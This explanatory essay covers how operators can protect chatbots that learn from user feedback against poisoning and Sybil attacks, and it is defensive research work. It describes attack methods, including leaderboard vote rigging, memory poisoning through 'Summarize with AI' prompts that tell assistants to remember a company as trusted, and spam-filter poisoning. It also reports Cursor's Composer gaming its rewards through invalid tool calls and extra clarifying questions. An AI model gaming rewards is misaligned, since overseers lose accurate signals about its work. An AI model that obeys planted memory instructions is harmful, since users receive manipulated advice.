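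Attackers can also damage other people's records. If the operator judges users by how often they agree with the crowd, attackers who dominate an obscure subject can make honest experts on it look unreliable. Those experts may then lose influence on other subjects too. Judging users against verified examples would prevent this, but only on subjects where the operator has such examples.

### Honest people who disagree

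A user who corrects the chatbot's mistakes necessarily disagrees with it, so if the operator treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith, the chatbot's most useful teachers may have the worst records. In SafetyMix, removing users and examples raised the error from 4% to 5% even when everyone was a helper. The increase was small, but these helpers were labelling fairly easy messages that the classifier could also learn to label, rather than correcting anyone's mistakes.

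Comparing users with each other instead of with the model protects someone who corrects an error that other users also recognize, but not someone who corrects an error most of them share. If most people who comment on burns think butter helps, a doctor who recommends cold water will look like an unreliable annotator. Latent class analysis might even classify the doctor as a consistent troll and count the doctor's correct answers as evidence that butter works.

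A preference that differs from the majority's may not be an error. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference, though they describe this as a statistical convenience, not a claim that only one answer is right. Their method still gives a lower score to someone with consistent minority tastes. It also classified many more comparisons as ties than a simple vote did (29% instead of 12% in one dataset) and left the ties out of training. Some of those ties were probably noise, and others may have reflected real differences between groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that excluding inconsistent annotators can discard valid information along with the noise.

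An operator can reduce the harm by checking a message from a user with a bad record instead of deleting it. A reviewer who looked at the doctor's corrections would quickly see that they were right and could add them to the verified examples. Reviewers' time is limited, so this works best for users who disagree often and on subjects where a mistake matters.

### The privacy cost

The operator can only build a user's record by linking their messages over time. A year of messages about health, money and a failing marriage reveals far more about someone than a single message about a rash. Removing user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, gives people some protection. The operator can still weight each message by its sender's record if it does so before removing the IDs.

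The operator could also keep only a running total for each account, such as the number of messages and their average score, and not the messages themselves. This is much less intrusive, but if the operator later improves its classifier, it can't rescore the old messages. Separate records for each subject would reveal more, since even a list of subjects can show that someone often asks about addiction.

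Operators could try to manage without IDs. One of Huang and colleagues' datasets had none, so they used each judgment's position in the data in place of an ID for the person who made it. Most of the results still improved, but they warn that this adds noise. It also wouldn't help much against a troll whose messages are scattered among millions of others. Internet addresses are another substitute, but everyone in a university hall may share one, and an attacker can change theirs. Latent class analysis creates a different privacy problem, because it needs several people to judge the same message. Ilagan points out that this could mean showing users extracts from each other's conversations, which people who confide in a chatbot are unlikely to expect.

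## Limiting how much any one user can teach

A user's record doesn't help much with new accounts, or with attackers who behave well until they have earned trust. An operator can instead limit how much it learns from each user, whether or not that user seems honest. An *influence cap* is an upper bound on how much one user's input can change the model. A *rate limit* is an influence cap that applies to a period of time, such as ten ratings a day.

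The simplest limit is on how many messages a user can send. This is easy to enforce, but it also restricts heavy users who have no interest in teaching the chatbot. The operator can instead limit how many of each user's messages are used in training. Someone could then send a thousand messages a month while the operator trains on only ten of them.

Those ten examples may still have very different effects. In training, each example produces a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. An unusual example can produce a much larger gradient than an ordinary one, so an attacker might change the model more with ten examples than an honest user does with a hundred. To prevent this, the operator has to limit the size of the gradients as well as the number of examples.

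Limiting the number of examples from each user is useful even without attackers, because a few people write far more than everyone else. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender contributed two of the 240,173 training records, but one contributed 5,049, or about 2% of the total.

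Chua and colleagues found that capping each sender at five records did little harm compared with a cap of ten. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It was 23.0 with a cap of two records per sender, 19.9 with a cap of five and 19.5 with a cap of ten. Jin and colleagues' work on follow-up messages also suggests that variety helps, since a model learned more from 1,268 users than another did from the same amount of data from ten users.

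The operator also has to decide which of a user's examples to keep. In some of the Enron experiments, keeping the longest emails worked slightly better than choosing at random. But an attacker who knew this rule could write long messages, so choosing at random is probably safer.

### Two hundred accounts

A cap applies to each account, but one person can have many accounts. If an operator uses at most ten examples from each account in each round of training, an attacker with 200 Sybil accounts can still contribute 2,000 examples per round. Just 25 accounts could supply 250 examples, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and 20 could supply the 200 ratings that Hillel and colleagues used.

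Those experiments don't show that 2,000 examples would contaminate a commercial chatbot. Souly's attackers wrote whole documents for pretraining, and Hillel's ratings made up a tenth of a small training set. But a cap of ten doesn't keep a determined attacker below the numbers that have worked in experiments.

Tightening the cap from ten examples to one would reduce the attacker's total to 200, but honest users could contribute only a tenth as much. The cap also resets every round, so with a cap of ten, a single account could contribute 250 examples over 25 rounds. A lifetime cap would prevent this, but the chatbot would eventually stop learning from its most loyal users.

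*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why it is hard to stop people from creating extra identities in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks often give several computers the same job so that one bad computer can't spoil it. This fails if those computers are really one computer using several names.

If a network required every participant to solve a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could still pass as 50 participants. Everyone would also have to solve the puzzles at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker could use the same computer for any number of identities, one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent fake identities either. If three members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker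 who controls three members can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A chatbot company is a central authority, so it could in principle limit each person to one account, but it would have to know who everyone is. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification in practice requires a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

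A company can use a cheaper check, such as sending a code to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what sellers charge to get a fake account past this check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 200 accounts would cost $20, $52 and $986.

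The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Platforms can also make fake accounts harder to create by rejecting virtual phone numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another, largely because of the difference between virtual and physical SIMs.

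An operator could also have its chatbot learn only from paying customers. If a subscription cost $20 a month, 200 accounts would cost $4,000 a month. This would deter pranksters, though perhaps not a company trying to promote its product. But the chatbot would learn nothing from people who can't afford a subscription.

### Manipulating Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides some of the best data on how many accounts and votes an attacker would need. Its users see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The attacks described here are simulations based on records of real votes. In January 2025 the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

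Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks on a ranking based on about 1.7 million votes. Their attacker first has to work out which models wrote the replies. A simple classifier that counted the words in a reply could usually recognise a chosen model about 95% of the time. The attacker votes for that model whenever it appears, and otherwise moves on without voting. This means sending far more prompts than votes:

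| Change in the model's rank | Votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A limit on prompts would therefore obstruct this attacker much more than a limit on votes. To move a model from fifth to first place, the attacker would need 32 accounts if each could cast 100 votes, but 2,060 accounts if each could send 100 prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues give a formula for the cost:

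cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account allows, and the brackets mean rounding up. The classifier would cost an estimated $440. At the American price for verifying a phone number, 2,060 accounts would add about $536. The limit would roughly double the cost of the attack, but a company that wanted the top place could easily afford it.

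Making each action more expensive could be more effective. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to keep writing new ones and training classifiers for them, at an estimated $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. But this expense wouldn't deter the owner of a model whose replies carry a hidden watermark, because the owner wouldn't need a classifier.

A limit on prompts would protect a chatbot much less than it protects Chatbot Arena. An attacker on Arena sends about 66 prompts for each useful vote because the site chooses the models at random. In Hillel's attack, the attacker knows which model is replying. GPT-5 gave the false answer often enough that the attacker would need two or three prompts for each useful rating.

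These limits also affect honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting a rate limit from records of normal use, for example at the median. A limit at the median would restrict almost half of the site's honest users whenever they were as active as usual.

Attackers can also make more use of each prompt by voting in every contest, even when the model they are promoting isn't in it. This works because a model's rank depends partly on how its rivals perform against other models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* simulated this strategy with 20,000 votes. It raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when attackers tried to influence only that model's own contests.

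The paper also tested a filter that discarded surprising results, such as a win for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Attackers who voted in every contest still gained six or seven places. A test for unusual voting patterns worked better at first. But by voting normally about a fifth of the time, one kind of attacker reduced the test's detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

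In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found an attack that doesn't require any dishonest votes. The attacker asks questions that suit a particular model, then votes for the better reply, so checking whether votes are honest couldn't catch it. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes, adding up to 10,000 from contests in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. That would limit the influence of a large number of Hungarian prompts, but it could give each vote in a rarely used language much more influence than a vote in English.

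Dilution works better on Chatbot Arena than in the poisoning experiments. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas Souly's attacks needed about the same number of documents at every scale. This is probably because every vote affects the same ranking, so honest votes offset hostile ones whatever the topic of the conversation. A cap on each account's share of the data should therefore protect a ranking better than what a chatbot says about an obscure subject.

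### Averages that resist outliers

Ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and one extreme value can move an average a long way. Suppose nine honest users would each raise a weight by between 0.9 and 1.1 units, with an average of 1, and an attacker would lower it by 100. The mean of all ten values is −9.1. The median, which for ten values is the midpoint of the middle two, is still between 0.9 and 1.1.

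If the attacker changes −100 to −1,000,000, the mean falls to about −100,000, but the median doesn't change. Attackers have to supply at least half of the values to force the median outside the range of the honest values.

But the median is a poor way to combine what honest users teach a chatbot, because they teach it different things. If three users in a hundred correct a drug dose, the other 97 may have almost no effect on the weights involved. The median change to those weights will then be close to zero, so the chatbot won't learn the correction, just as it wouldn't learn a false dose from three attackers. The mean lets a small group teach the chatbot something nobody else mentions, whether it is true or false.

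Chua and colleagues tried a related method that checks whether most users' gradients are close together. If they are, it discards the outliers and averages the rest. If they aren't, it stops. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that everyone's text comes from the same distribution, and Chua and colleagues concluded that such assumptions may be too restrictive for real applications.

*Clipping* is a gentler method that keeps every user's contribution but limits its size. The operator averages the gradients from one user's examples to get g, then calculates

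clipped g = g / max(1, length of g / C).

If the clipping threshold C is 1, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.5 stays the same. In a batch of 1,000 accounts, no single account can then contribute more than 1/1,000 of a unit to the average. However, clipping doesn't limit the combined influence of many accounts. If 200 Sybil accounts in that batch all pushed in the same direction, they could contribute 0.2 units, while the honest users' gradients might largely cancel out.

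### User-level differential privacy

*Differential privacy* combines clipping with random noise. Researchers developed it to stop a trained model from revealing what was in its training data. It also limits poisoning, because any one person's data, including an attacker's, has very little effect on the model.

Chua and colleagues describe how to apply differential privacy to users. At each step of training, the operator picks a random batch of users. For each user, the operator averages the gradients from some of that user's records and clips the average. The operator then averages the clipped gradients across users, adds noise, and updates the model. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular user was included.

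The guarantee compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes all the data from an extra user. For any possible outcome of training,

P(outcome with the user) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the user) + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. The same inequality holds if the two datasets swap places.

Ignoring δ, adding k users can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.5 and, without any attackers, training has a 0.1% chance of producing a chatbot that recommends butter for burns. One attacking account can multiply this chance by at most 1.65, to 0.165%, and ten accounts can multiply it by at most 148, to 14.8%. With 14 accounts, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 227 for ten accounts.

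The formula gives a worst case. A real attack by 14 accounts might do far less, and would not necessarily take over the chatbot. But an operator who wanted a mathematical guarantee against 200 accounts would need a much smaller ε, which requires more noise or many more users.

A guarantee that covers single examples is weaker for a user who contributes many. If ε is 0.5 for each example and an account contributes ten, the factor for that account is about 148. Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a user who contributes to twelve monthly rounds at 0.5 each has a total of 6 and a factor of about 403.

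The noise also makes the model worse. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the Enron emails, its perplexity was about 34 to 35 at ε = 1, compared with about 20 without privacy. Perplexity rose less on a collection of book summaries, from about 26 to 27. At ε = 8, perplexity on the emails improved to about 28.5, but a single user could then multiply the probability of an outcome by nearly 3,000.

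GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and isn't a chatbot, so these results may not predict how much performance a modern chatbot would lose. But *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with differential privacy, usually at the level of single examples, still often produces substantially worse models than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Influence that users have to earn

A fixed cap gives a nurse who has corrected the chatbot for years no more influence than an account opened this morning. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the *influence limiter*, an alternative they introduced in 2007. They designed it for systems that use people's ratings to predict what someone else will like, such as a film or a book.

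Each time a user rates a film, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for another viewer. When that viewer rates the film, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Users gain influence when their ratings improve predictions and lose influence when their ratings make predictions worse.

The system limits each new rating so that the damage it could do is at most the user's net contribution so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to guard against, and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate from them. If c is 1 unit of prediction error and n is 200, each account starts with an allowance of 0.005. An account that has reduced the error by 0.3 can do at most 0.305 units of damage.

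An attacker who uses all of this influence to do harm causes a net loss of only 0.005 units, because the earlier ratings were helpful. With 200 accounts, the net damage can't exceed 1 unit. This holds even if most of the raters are attackers.

The limiter also makes it harder to gain trust with little effort. A user who upvotes decent recipes gains almost no trust if the system already predicts that people will like them, because the upvotes barely change its predictions.

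The bound is less reassuring for a chatbot because the limiter adds up errors on every subject, so an attacker could use influence earned on recipes to spread a false drug dose. A wrong recipe and a wrong dose might count as equal prediction errors, but the wrong dose would be more harmful. Separate allowances for each subject would help, but honest users would need longer to build them up, as they would with separate reputations.

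The limiter also needs something to check its predictions against, such as a trained reviewer's later verdict on a chatbot's reply. Resnick and Sami count only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, not its effect on later predictions. This is a serious gap for a chatbot that trains on ratings, because contamination is by definition a lasting change.

The possible damage also grows with the number of accounts an attacker controls. If the operator plans for 200 fake accounts and the attacker has 2,000, the possible damage is ten times as large as the operator planned for. Resnick and Sami proved that no useful recommender can resist an attacker with unlimited accounts, because a recommender that could would have to ignore honest users as well.

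### Learning from one vote at a time

An operator can also limit how much information passes from all its users to the model. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes BBoxER, which trains a model without calculating gradients from users' data. It makes a small change to some of the model's weights and compares the new version with the best one so far. The comparison could be a vote among users who try both versions. The training algorithm receives only which version won and uses that to choose the next change.

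To affect the final model, an attacker has to change the result of at least one comparison. Labiad and colleagues give this upper bound on the probability that an attack changes the final model:

b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

There are b rounds of comparison, each with s independent votes, and the attacker can alter up to m votes in each round. If every account has one vote per round, m is the number of accounts the attacker controls.

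The published bound is too low by a factor of about two. The proof assumes that, with s votes, the probability of any exact vote count is at most 1/√(2πs). With two votes this gives 28%, but two people who choose at random split evenly 50% of the time. Doubling the bound corrects the error.

Suppose there are 150 rounds with 100 million votes in each, and the attacker can alter ten votes per round. The published formula gives an upper bound of 12.6% on the chance that the final model changes, and the corrected formula gives 25%. If the attacker can alter 200 votes per round, the operator would need about 230 billion votes per round to bring the corrected bound down to 10%, and no chatbot has that many users.

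The bound is so weak because it assumes that every vote is nearly a tie. If a million people vote and 51% prefer one version, that version wins by about 20,000 votes, and altering 200 votes won't change the result. An attacker can still tip close votes, and there may be a lot of them when many small changes to a model are about equally popular. The bound also doesn't measure how bad the resulting model would be. A version that narrowly lost the honest vote may be almost as good as the winner, unless it has a fault that most voters didn't notice.

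This method can't teach a chatbot many facts. A vote between two versions provides one bit of information, so 150 rounds provide 150 bits. In ordinary text encoding, the sentence "Put burns under cold water" takes 208 bits. Users could make the chatbot a little clearer or more accurate in general, but the nurse couldn't use this method to pass on a list of corrections.

Labiad and colleagues tested BBoxER on modern chat models, though with school maths problems instead of users' votes. After 300 rounds, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 80.0% to 83.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. In a separate comparison on a Llama model of the same size, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.9 percentage points, and fine-tuning with example-level differential privacy at ε = 8 gained 2.1. BBoxER gained 2.0 points after 300 rounds and 3.9 after 1,200.

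So both methods can improve a modern chat model, but these experiments don't show that either can give it a useful guarantee against poisoning. The differential privacy bound, with ε at 8, allows one example to multiply the probability of an outcome by nearly 3,000. BBoxER had 7,473 maths problems to learn from, and its published bound is 208% even with only 150 rounds and one altered result in each.

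## Where a lesson is stored and when it takes effect

Filters, reputations and caps will all let some bad lessons through. An operator can still reduce the harm by deciding whom a lesson affects and when it takes effect. Recommending butter for burns is much less serious if only one user's chatbot does it than if everyone's does. And if the operator waits a month before training on that advice, someone has a month to notice that it is wrong.

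### Three places to keep a lesson

A chatbot can keep what it learns in its shared weights, in a small set of extra weights for each user, or in written notes:

| Where the lesson is | Whom it affects | Can people read it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Everyone | No | Retrain, or return to an older version |
| Per-user weights | One user | No | Reset that user's weights |
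| Written memory | Usually one user | Yes | Delete the note |

Written notes are the easiest to correct. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps notes on each user's preferences. When a user asks for their favourite drink, the assistant checks its notes, and if it finds nothing relevant, it asks the user. A language model then decides whether the user's response to the drink contains a preference worth keeping. For example, if the assistant brings a Coke, the system revises its note if the user says they prefer tea when they are sleepy, but not if they only say "Thank you".

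In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, Liang and colleagues show that asking questions beforehand isn't enough. If the user's favourite drink changes, an assistant that never learns from complaints can keep bringing the old one indefinitely, because nothing in its notes prompts it to ask. An assistant that updates its notes after the first complaint makes about one mistake per change.

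This system accepts everything the user tells it. That makes sense for drink preferences, because users know their own tastes best, but it makes less sense for first aid. A private note that recommends butter for burns can still hurt the user who supplied it, or that user's children.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares removing a lesson from weights to brain surgery. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. With per-user weights, the operator still can't pick out one bad lesson, but it can erase everything the chatbot has learned from one user without affecting anyone else.

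### Updating one user's weights

Storing separate weights for each user used to take a lot of space. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced TAP-PER, a method that needs only about 32,000 numbers per user, 130 times fewer than an earlier method. These numbers form a *prefix* that the model processes like eight extra tokens before the user's question. TAP-PER adds a second prefix calculated from the user's past records, giving more weight to recent and relevant ones. All users share the main model, the network that calculates the second prefix, and an adapter that helps the model use both prefixes.

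Cao and colleagues tested whether TAP-PER could keep learning from new feedback. One task was to tag films as a particular user would, and the other was to write titles for research papers in a particular author's style. They trained the system on the first half of each user's history, then gave it the second half in five chunks:

| What changed after each chunk | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No improvement |
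| Only the user's own prefix | Steady improvement on paper titles, less on film tags |
| The user's prefix and the shared parts of TAP-PER | Within about one point of full retraining on both tasks |
| Full retraining on all the data so far | The standard for comparison |

The difference between the tasks probably comes from the amount of data. The average user had 443 records for paper titles but only 56 for film tags, so each chunk contained about six tags.

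Only the second option keeps new lessons private. The third also changes parts that everyone uses, so a false lesson from one user could affect others. But users with short histories benefit most from the shared updates, and most chatbot users probably give very little feedback.

Updating only the prefix worked well despite random errors. When Cao and colleagues corrupted 30% of the feedback on paper titles, a score for overlap with the real titles fell only from 0.476 to 0.468. They did not test deliberate attacks, in which the errors would all push the model in the same direction.

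The saving in space is also smaller than it looks. Besides the prefix, TAP-PER stores a list of numbers for each of the user's past records. For someone with 1,000 records, these lists take up about 8.2 megabytes, roughly as much as the earlier method's weights would at the same precision. The lists encode private behaviour, so Cao and colleagues recommend encrypting them and letting users delete them.

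### Private lessons from strangers

Private storage stops users from teaching each other's chatbots, but an assistant may also read web pages, emails and documents written by other people. If text in one of them gets the assistant to save a note, the text's author has taught the assistant something without having an account. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

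In February, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were already trying this. Many websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some companies used the prompt to request a summary and then tell the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. The most aggressive tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising in the assistant's memory.

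Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links people had received by email. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the notes. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Even so, the method could spread a lesson widely, because 10,000 people can click the same button even though each note affects only one user.

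Microsoft's defences include blocking known attack patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete their assistant's memories. Separating instructions from content should work better against a sentence hidden in a document than against these buttons, which put the company's words where the user normally types. Microsoft also suggests that security teams search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but an advertiser could avoid that search by writing "keep in mind" instead. It would probably help more if the assistant showed users each new note and asked them to approve it, although busy people might do so without reading it.

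Notes can also spread from one agent to another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about agents that learn on the job, predicts that agents will share memories or even weight updates, because passing everything through conversation is inefficient. Copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already share an instruction file while working on the same task. If one copy saved a bad instruction there, the others would read it too.

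One weakness of written notes is that an agent can copy a text file much more easily than it can steal a model's weights. But people can read the file, and a filter can check what the agent kept. The post therefore treats shared memories that nobody can read as the greater danger.

### Holding new data back

Lessons for the shared weights need more caution because they reach everyone. An operator can put them through a staged release:

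1. Hold new conversations and ratings in quarantine for a fixed time.
2. Train a copy of the current model, called the candidate, on the data that pass the filters.
3. Compare the candidate with the current model on tests that users can't influence.
4. Give the candidate to a small group of users and watch for problems.
5. Release it to everyone, but keep the old weights in case it has to be withdrawn.

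Holding messages in quarantine before the system learns from them gives the operator more evidence. One message recommending butter looks like an honest mistake, but two hundred similar messages from new accounts in the same month look like a campaign. A system that learns from each message as it arrives has to judge the first one before it has seen the rest. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly argues that bad examples are harder to detect when attackers supply them one at a time than when a filter can check a complete dataset at once. Meta's researchers had the advantage of seeing messages together because they trained BlenderBot 3 in batches.

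### Reject on negative impact

The comparison in the third step has a precedent in spam filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a program that learns which words are typical of spam. The attack emails were spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. They were correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so SpamBayes learned that ordinary words were signs of spam. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate emails.

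Their defence, *reject on negative impact*, measures the harm that one message does:

impact = errors after training with the message − errors after training without it

Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on 20 emails, with and without the suspicious email, and tested both versions on 50 emails. They repeated this with five different samples and averaged the results. Each attack email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate emails, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 extra errors. A threshold between these numbers caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

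The defence failed against a more focused attack. A contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. Training on this spam makes the filter more likely to block the bid, but has little effect on how it classifies the test emails, because none of them resembles the bid. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how SpamBayes classified it 60% of the time.

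A chatbot's operator would have the same problem with a false claim about an obscure drug. Retraining a large model for every message would also be too expensive, so the operator would have to test messages in batches. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so the operator should compare a model trained on everything with one trained on everything except the suspicious batch.

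### Attackers who can't go back in time

Most defences assume that attackers can supply only a limited number of examples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes instead that attackers have a limited amount of time. An attacker may be able to send a million messages today, but can't backdate any of them to last year. This assumption suits a chatbot well, because the operator records when each message arrives.

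Wang and Feizi measure an attack by its *duration* and its *earliness*, which is how long before the end of data collection it began. If collection ends at the end of December and an attacker is active in October and November, the duration is two months and the earliness is three.

Their defence trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline, and 17 choose politics while seven choose travel. An attacker who started four months ago can control at most four votes. Even if all four switch from politics to travel, politics wins by 13 to 11. The attacker would need at least five months to change the result, however many fake headlines they submitted each month.

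Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between 2012 and 2017. With 24 monthly models, they could guarantee the answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, though the task was hard and an ordinary model got only 54% of headlines right.

If each model trains on several months of data, the protection against short attacks gets weaker. With three months of data per model, a one-month attack can affect three of the voting models.

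This method would be difficult to use for a whole chatbot. Votes on a headline's category are easy to count because there are only 41 categories, but 24 chatbots could give 24 differently worded answers, and an operator would have to run all of them. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by using one language model throughout and training only a small final layer each month. An operator might similarly train adapters and have them vote on simple questions, such as whether a draft reply is safe.

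Voting also delays true lessons. If the older models all agree on an answer that has just become wrong, the newer ones could take 13 months to outvote them. An attacker who keeps a campaign going for a year or more can also outlast the guarantee.

### When a whole batch is bad

Updating a chatbot one batch at a time may make it easier to attack than training it on the full dataset at once, because an attacker who could never supply most of the data might supply most of one small batch.

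*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested data poisoning on image classifiers that learn a few new categories at a time without keeping the old images. In one experiment, each batch contained two categories, and the attacker blurred every training image in one category of one batch. By the end of training, accuracy was 43.8% on categories from earlier batches, compared with 62.3% without the attack, and 50.2% on categories from later batches, compared with 63.9%. When a model learned all the categories together, the same blurred images did almost no harm to the other categories.

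Training again on 2,000 images saved from earlier batches also protected the other categories. But the attacker had poisoned only one batch, so the saved images were certain to be clean. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a real operator couldn't be sure of this.

The attack was also hard to notice with an ordinary test. Operators often set aside part of a new batch to check what the model has learned from the rest. Some of these test images were blurred too, so the model did reasonably well on them and much worse on clean ones. To detect contamination, operators need test data from a source the attacker can't tamper with.

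Pawlak and colleagues proposed saving the model's weights before it trains on each batch and checking for poison afterwards. Their check measures how much the model's activations changed during training on the batch, and how quickly that change builds up from layer to layer. If it builds up faster than it did for an early batch that they assume was clean, the system restores the saved weights and skips the new batch.

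At one setting, this caught 80% of batches when the attacker had corrupted every image and 60% when the attacker had corrupted half the categories. A more sensitive setting caught 80% of the half-corrupted batches but also rejected 20% of clean ones. With that setting, if 8% of batches were poisoned, about three-quarters of the rejected batches would be clean.

These were small image classifiers, and the attacks only worked well when nearly all the images in the affected categories were corrupted. An attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat one false claim would probably change its activations much less, and the check might not detect the change.

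### Composer's five-hour updates

Frequent updates make batches smaller and leave less time to check them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates its coding model, Composer, more often than most companies update theirs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

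In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It adjusts all the model's weights, then runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. Cursor works quickly because this kind of training is most reliable when the data come from the same version it is training. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

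The method modestly improved Composer 1.5. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of its edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

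In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. If Cursor had done nothing, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the shift through monitoring and adjusted the rewards. Its tests before release apparently hadn't stopped the shift, perhaps because each version asked only slightly more questions than the last.

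Neither failure came from hostile users, and Jackson and colleagues describe no defence against such users. A kept edit is harder to fake than a thumbs up, but an attacker could open a worthless project and keep every insecure edit Composer made. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, so one such project would probably make little difference to Composer's general habits, though it might matter more for a rarely used programming library. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These would limit how far a bad lesson could spread, but a version that learned from 50 people would be easier for one of them to influence.

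### What release tests miss

Release tests are good at finding broad damage, such as a model that has become worse at arithmetic or refuses everything. Contamination is often much narrower. For example, the poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments hardly changed the model's general knowledge score. A backdoor is even harder to find because the tester has to include the right trigger in the test.

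A trial with a small group of users has the same weakness. Suppose one conversation in a million concerns a certain drug, and the operator gives the candidate to 10,000 people who have 20 conversations each. The chance that anyone asks about the drug during the trial is only about 18%. Anyone who does ask must also recognise that the answer is wrong and report it. If users enjoy the fault, the trial may even make the candidate look better, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

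The operator can improve its chances by taking test questions from the quarantined conversations. If an unusual number of those conversations mention burns, a trusted reviewer can check whether the candidate's advice about burns has changed. Reusing whole prompts from the data could also reveal some backdoors, because the poisoned examples normally contain the trigger. But reusing prompts would have missed the first half of Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack, which had almost no visible effect after clean preference training.

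Small losses can also add up across releases. Suppose an operator accepts any candidate that scores no more than 0.1 points below the current model on a safety test. After 50 releases, the model could be five points worse even though every candidate passed. The operator should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the latest one.

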